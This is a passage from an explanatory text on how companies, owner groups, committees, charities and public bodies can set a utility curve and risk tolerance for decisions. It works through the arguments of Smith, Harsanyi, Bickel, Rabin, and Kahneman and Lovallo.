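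On this reasoning, risk rarely matters much to a large company's decisions. A $10 billion company whose risk tolerance is at least its value should give up at most about $4.5 million to avoid the risk of a project whose results have a standard deviation of $300 million. Howard reported that risk attitude was a practical concern in only 5% to 10% of business analyses, even though he used much lower risk tolerances.

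Smith's calculation covers only gambles that are unrelated to the shareholders' other risks. If a project does badly whenever the economy does, its losses come when the shareholders' other investments are also falling, so a small stake protects them less. Smith also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities and the payoffs already include any costs of bankruptcy or emergency borrowing.

### When the owners disagree

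A small company cannot assume that its owners have tiny stakes. Smith gives an example in which three owners each hold a third of the firm but have different attitudes to risk. The last column shows how much each would like the firm to pay for an even chance of $5 million or nothing.

| Owner | Own risk tolerance | Tolerance wanted for the firm | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.0 million | $6 million | $1.99 million |
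| 2 | $3.3 million | $10 million | $2.20 million |
| 3 | $3.0 million | $9 million | $2.18 million |

Smith proposes a minimal condition for acting in the owners' interests. The firm should prefer an option if at least one owner prefers it and no owner prefers the alternative. Under this condition, the firm must value the gamble at between $1.99 million and $2.20 million, but the condition alone does not determine the exact value.

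The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 what more a group needs for a single curve. If the owners and the firm all obey expected utility, and the firm respects preferences that all the owners share, then the firm's utility function must be a weighted sum of the owners' functions:

u(x) = λ₁u₁(s₁x) + λ₂u₂(s₂x) + … + λₙuₙ(sₙx)

where sᵢ is an owner's share of the firm and λᵢ is the weight on that owner's utility.

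Choosing the weights is the main difficulty, because each owner's utilities have an arbitrary unit. Doubling one owner's utilities would double her influence on the sum unless we also halved her weight, so someone has to decide how the owners' utilities compare. Harsanyi's formula does not narrow the range in the table, since almost all the weight could go to any one owner.

Other critics, including Peter Diamond in 1967, object that the weighted sum ignores fairness. Suppose a family firm has one seat on its board to give to one of two siblings, who want it equally and have equal weights. The weighted sum is the same whether the firm gives the seat to the elder sibling or tosses a coin, but many people would think the coin toss fairer. A defender of the weighted sum can answer that being treated fairly is part of each sibling's outcome, but the analyst then has to measure how much each sibling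 cares about fairness.

Owners can reduce their disagreement by trading shares. In Smith's example, if the three owners hold shares in proportion to their risk tolerances (24%, 40% and 36%), they all want the firm to have a risk tolerance of about $8.3 million for small gambles. If they could trade shares in the $5 million gamble itself, they would all value it at roughly $2.15 million, within about $2,000 of each other.

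The market price of that gamble would be only $1.80 million, because the price depends on what one more share is worth to people who already carry a lot of the same risk. A firm that maximised its market price would therefore take a sure $2 million instead of the gamble, even though all three owners prefer the gamble. This counts against the view that a firm needs no curve and can leave the question to the market. The difference matters most for firms with few owners, because in a large company the risk premium on a typical project is tiny by either calculation.

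### What a committee's approval rule does

Csaszar and Eklund derive an organisation's curve from its decision procedure, without using weights. They assume that people judge projects with some random error, so that a member with utility u for a project approves it with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−u)). They combine the members' probabilities according to the organisation's rule, then look for the utility curve that would give a single person the same probabilities of approval.

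In their example, one member's utility for a project that gains x is 5 + x, and the other's is −5 + 3x. Both curves are straight lines, so neither member cares about risk. If both must approve, the organisation's curve roughly follows the lowest of three values, which are each member's utility and the sum of the two. If one approval is enough, it roughly follows the highest of the three.

For an even chance of gaining or losing 10, the curve for unanimity gives the loss a utility of −40 and the gain 15. The average is −12.5, which is as bad as a sure loss of 2.5. The curve for a single approval gives the loss −5 and the gain 40. The average is 17.5, which is as good as a sure gain of 4.4. The same two people therefore appear cautious when both must approve and bold when one approval is enough.

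These figures assume that the organisation applies its combined curve to the gamble. If the two members voted on the gamble directly, each would value it at its average, zero, and the committee would treat it exactly like a project sure to gain nothing. It would approve either one less than 1% of the time if approval had to be unanimous, and more than 99% of the time if a single approval were enough. The voting rule changes how good a project has to be to win approval, but it does not by itself make a committee of risk-neutral people dislike risk.

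Csaszar and Eklund point out that their method combines choices, so it does not have to compare one person's utilities with another's. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining preferences can meet a few reasonable conditions, but this is not an obstacle for them because they are describing an actual rule, not looking for an ideal one. Their curve can therefore predict what a company will do, but it cannot settle whose attitude the company should follow.

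### How much caution a company's costs can justify

Bickel accepts that diversified shareholders don't mind the risks of a single company. "Corporations do not have utility functions, per se," he writes. But uncertainty can cost shareholders money in ways that an analysis of a project usually leaves out. A company's utility curve is then a shortcut for including those costs, and Bickel estimated how curved it should be to account for three kinds of them.

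The first is financial distress. A company close to bankruptcy loses customers, suppliers and staff, and pays lawyers. Bickel's typical company has a portfolio worth 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and debts of 0.35. Its chance of distress is 1.5%, and distress would cost it 0.2. If it loses 0.1, the chance of distress rises to 3.3%, but if it gains 0.1, the chance falls only to 0.6%. An even chance of gaining or losing 0.1 therefore raises the average chance of distress by about half a percentage point.

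For a company worth $1 billion, distress justifies a risk tolerance of 5.6 times the company's whole value by Bickel's formula. With that risk tolerance, an even chance of gaining or losing $100 million is about $0.9 million worse than no gamble. Shareholders own $650 million of the company, so setting risk tolerance at one-fifth of market value would give a risk tolerance of $130 million and a risk premium of $35 million for the same gamble.

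Raising money from outside is another cost. Outsiders know less than managers about a company's prospects, so they pay less for its shares than they are worth, and banks charge fees. A company that runs short of its own cash may therefore drop a good project. Extra cash is worth less the more the company already has, because it has already funded its best projects and needs less outside money for the rest. Bickel uses estimates of these costs, and of how strongly investment follows cash flow, to calculate the implied risk tolerance.

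The table converts his results into multiples of the market value of the company's shares.

| Reason for caution | Implied risk tolerance |
|---|---|
| Distress, typical company | 8.6 |
| Distress, worst case | 6.2 |
| Borrowing at an extra cost of 2.6% | 15 |
| Selling shares at an extra cost of 16% | 1.4 |
| Selling shares at an extra cost of 100% | 0.375 |
| Rule of thumb | 0.2 |

Neither cost comes close to justifying the rule of thumb, even when Bickel assumes that outside money is implausibly expensive. He considers each cost alone, but adding them would not change this. If the risk premiums add up, distress and share sales at 16% together give a typical company a risk tolerance of about 1.2 times its market value.

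Managers' pay comes closer. Shareholders want a chief executive to work hard, so they tie some of the pay to the company's results. A chief executive who dislikes risk will then demand higher average pay when the results are more uncertain. Shareholders bear that extra cost even if they don't mind the uncertainty itself. Bickel shows that, under simple assumptions, the company should act with a risk tolerance of

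R = the manager's own risk tolerance / the manager's share of each dollar gained or lost.

Suppose a chief executive has a risk tolerance of $5 million and gains or loses $3.25 for every $1,000 that shareholders gain or lose, which was the median rate in a study of American companies from 1974 to 1986. The executive's implied risk tolerance for changes in shareholders' wealth is $5 million / 0.00325, or about $1.5 billion.

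Bickel applied the formula to oil, drug and chemical companies. On his middle assumptions, some had risk tolerances below one-fifth of their market value, while others had tolerances around five times market value. The results depend heavily on how cautious chief executives are and how much of their wealth they hold in their companies, and estimates of both vary widely. He concludes that managers' pay lends some support to the one-fifth rule but very little to the rule of one-sixth of book value.

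Smith and Bickel use the same arithmetic for the manager but draw different conclusions. Smith wants managers to disregard their own stakes when deciding for shareholders. In Bickel's model, even a loyal manager's stake costs shareholders money, because it raises the pay they must offer. Bickel's argument justifies caution only up to that cost.

Pay can also make managers bolder. *Non-concave Corporate Management with Option Incentives under Value-at-Risk Constraint* (2026) models a manager who dislikes risk but whose pay depends on stock options, and who can choose how volatile the company's value is. If the options pay out only when the company is worth more than $10 billion, a sure $9 billion gives the manager nothing from them, but an even chance of $7 billion or $11 billion might give a large payment. The model therefore limits the firm's value-at-risk, which is the loss the firm should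 exceed only with a small probability, such as 1%. This limit does not require anyone's curve, but it ignores how large a loss beyond it would be.

An adviser who uses a company curve should check whether the analyst has already subtracted the expected cost of financial distress from a project's payoffs. If so, a low risk tolerance chosen to reflect distress would count that cost twice.

### One project, a year's projects or total wealth

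The adviser must also decide which outcomes the curve covers, whoever supplies it. These can be the results of one project, the combined results of a year's projects, or the firm's total wealth afterwards. Bernoulli used total wealth. In 2000 Matthew Rabin proved that a concave curve over total wealth cannot plausibly explain ordinary caution about small gambles.

Suppose someone turns down an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11, whatever their wealth. The next $11 must then be worth no more to them than the last $10 they own. The same is true after they become $11 richer, so each further $11 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the $11 before. Added together, these values come to at most 11 times the value of the last $10 they owned at the start, however large the total gain.

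The losses grow in the opposite direction. Each time the person becomes $20 poorer, a loss of $10 hurts at least a tenth more than before. Losing $100 therefore costs at least

2 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + 1.331 + 1.4641) = 12.2

times as much as losing the last $10. Since 12.2 is greater than 11, this person must refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining any sum at all, even a billion dollars. Hardly anyone would do that.

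The result holds even if the person refuses only below a certain level of wealth. Someone with a concave curve who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 whenever their wealth is below $300,000 must also turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or gaining $12 million when their wealth is below $290,000.

The same problem arises for a company. If a manager refuses an even chance of losing $1 million or gaining $1.1 million, that refusal implies a risk tolerance of at most $11 million on an exponential utility curve. A company that follows this curve must then refuse every even chance of losing $7.6 million, however large the possible gain.

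Some economists reply that the axioms of expected utility do not specify what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are gains and losses from the present position, a utility curve with a bend at zero can explain the refusal of small gambles without implying such extreme caution about large ones. Others answer that choices then depend on a reference point, such as a company's target, and that this is a major departure from expected utility as a standard for good decisions.

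*A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) shows one way a bend at the reference point can avoid Rabin's conclusion. If the extra weight on a loss changes with the range of the gamble, a person who refuses every tiny even bet may still accept a large one with a big enough prize. This may explain how people behave, but it does not imply that a company should refuse the tiny bets.

Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, make a stronger case against refusing small bets. Almost everyone already faces other risks, such as those from investments. They prove that if this background risk is large enough and extreme losses are not too rare, accepting a small favourable gamble raises the chance of ending up with at least a given sum, whatever that sum is. Anyone who prefers more money to less should then accept, whatever the shape of their curve.

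The background risk does not need to be very large. For an even chance of gaining $11 or losing $10, a standard deviation of $200 is enough if the risk follows the logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat thicker tails than the normal distribution. For an even chance of gaining $550 or losing $500, about $10,000 is enough. An investor with $100,000 in a fund that tracks American shares faces a standard deviation of about $15,000 over a year. Yet in an earlier survey of an American bank's clients, whose median wealth was over $10 million, 71% said they would refuse the $550 gamble.

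The thresholds rise in proportion to the stakes. A company with an even chance of gaining $1.1 million or losing $1 million should accept if its other results have a standard deviation of about $20 million, are unrelated to the project and follow the same distribution. Many large companies' results vary far more than that, but the guarantee fails if very large losses are rarer than the distribution implies. Because normal distributions have such thin tails, Mu and colleagues need much larger background risks for them, and must also assume that the person's wealth cannot fall below some limit.

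People who still refuse are probably judging the gamble separately from everything else. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) explains this as a shortcut people take because they find it hard to combine risks from different sources, and because the gamble in front of them comes to mind more easily than their other wealth.

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues that managers do the same with projects. They tend to treat each decision as unique, so a manager can refuse all 20 of the projects in the last section one at a time. Each project offers an even chance of gaining $2 million or losing $1 million, and refusing one implies a risk tolerance below $2.1 million. With an exponential curve, the certainty equivalent of 20 unrelated projects is 20 times that of one, so the company must also refuse all 20 together, however unlikely an overall loss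 is.

Valuing the whole portfolio will therefore not correct a curve that came from questions about single projects. The adviser has to ask the manager about the year's total result. A manager who would accept the 20 projects together must have a risk tolerance above $2.1 million, and should then accept each one separately too.

Correcting only this caution can do harm. Kahneman and Lovallo argue that treating a project as unique also makes managers too optimistic, because they base their forecasts on their own plans instead of on how similar projects turned out. The two errors push in opposite directions. Suppose the real chance of success in the 20 projects is 30%, not 50%. Each project then loses $100,000 on average. A company that adopts a bolder curve without checking its forecasts will accept all 20 and can expect to lose $2 million, which the timid manager would have avoided by refusing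 them.

Even forecasts that are unbiased overall are too high on average for the projects that look best, because a project can look good partly because its value was overestimated. If the errors in the estimates vary as much as the projects' true values do, a project that seems $2 million better than average will typically be only $1 million better. A manager who demands a margin above break-even may be allowing for this, in which case the margin does not reflect dislike of risk and should not go into the curve.

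### Charities and public bodies

A charity has no shareholders, so its risk tolerance can't be calculated by dividing an owner's risk tolerance by their share. Its utility curve can instead be based on what its money achieves. Bickel's analysis of outside finance contains the main idea, which is that an organisation funds its best opportunities first, so each further dollar achieves less.

Suppose a charity can treat 200,000 people with its first $10 million, at $50 each, and another 100,000 with the next $10 million, at $100 each. A donor offers an even chance of $20 million or nothing. The gamble would treat 150,000 people on average, the same number as a sure $7.5 million. The average gift is $10 million, so the risk premium is $2.5 million, which the charity can calculate from its treatment costs without asking anyone about gambles.

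The charity's risk premium depends on whether it can save. If it could keep half of the $20 million for the next year, when it would otherwise have no money, it could treat 200,000 people in each year. The gamble would then treat 200,000 people on average, as many as a sure $10 million, and the risk premium would be zero. Rules that force an organisation to spend its whole budget by the end of the year therefore give it a reason to avoid risk.

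A charity's curve is also almost straight if it provides only a small part of the money for its cause. Suppose it gives $1 million a year to a cause that receives $1 billion in all, and the total benefit grows as spending to the power 0.6. Bickel uses this formula to illustrate returns on investment. If the charity doubles its gift, the benefit of an extra dollar falls by only about 0.04%. The charity is in a similar position to the shareholder with a millionth of a company.

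If a stock-market fall cut the income of every funder of a cause by 30%, an extra dollar would do about 15% more good than before. A charity should therefore be more cautious about losses that would hit the other funders at the same time than about losses that it alone would bear.

Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind made a similar argument for governments in 1970. If a project loses $1 billion and the government spreads the loss over 50 million taxpayers, each pays $20. As the number of taxpayers grows, the total cost of bearing the risk shrinks towards zero, provided that the project's results are unrelated to people's other income. The argument applies only to the part of a loss that the government spreads. If a flood barrier fails, most of the harm falls on the people who live behind it, and a curve based on a $20 loss for each of them would be badly wrong.

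Trustees fall between these cases, because they manage money for identifiable people. Smith applies his reasoning to the trustee of an estate. If a single heir with a risk tolerance of $500,000 will inherit everything, the trustee should use $500,000. If ten such heirs will share the estate equally, the trustee should use $5 million. With so few people involved, the trustee can ask them about their risk tolerance.
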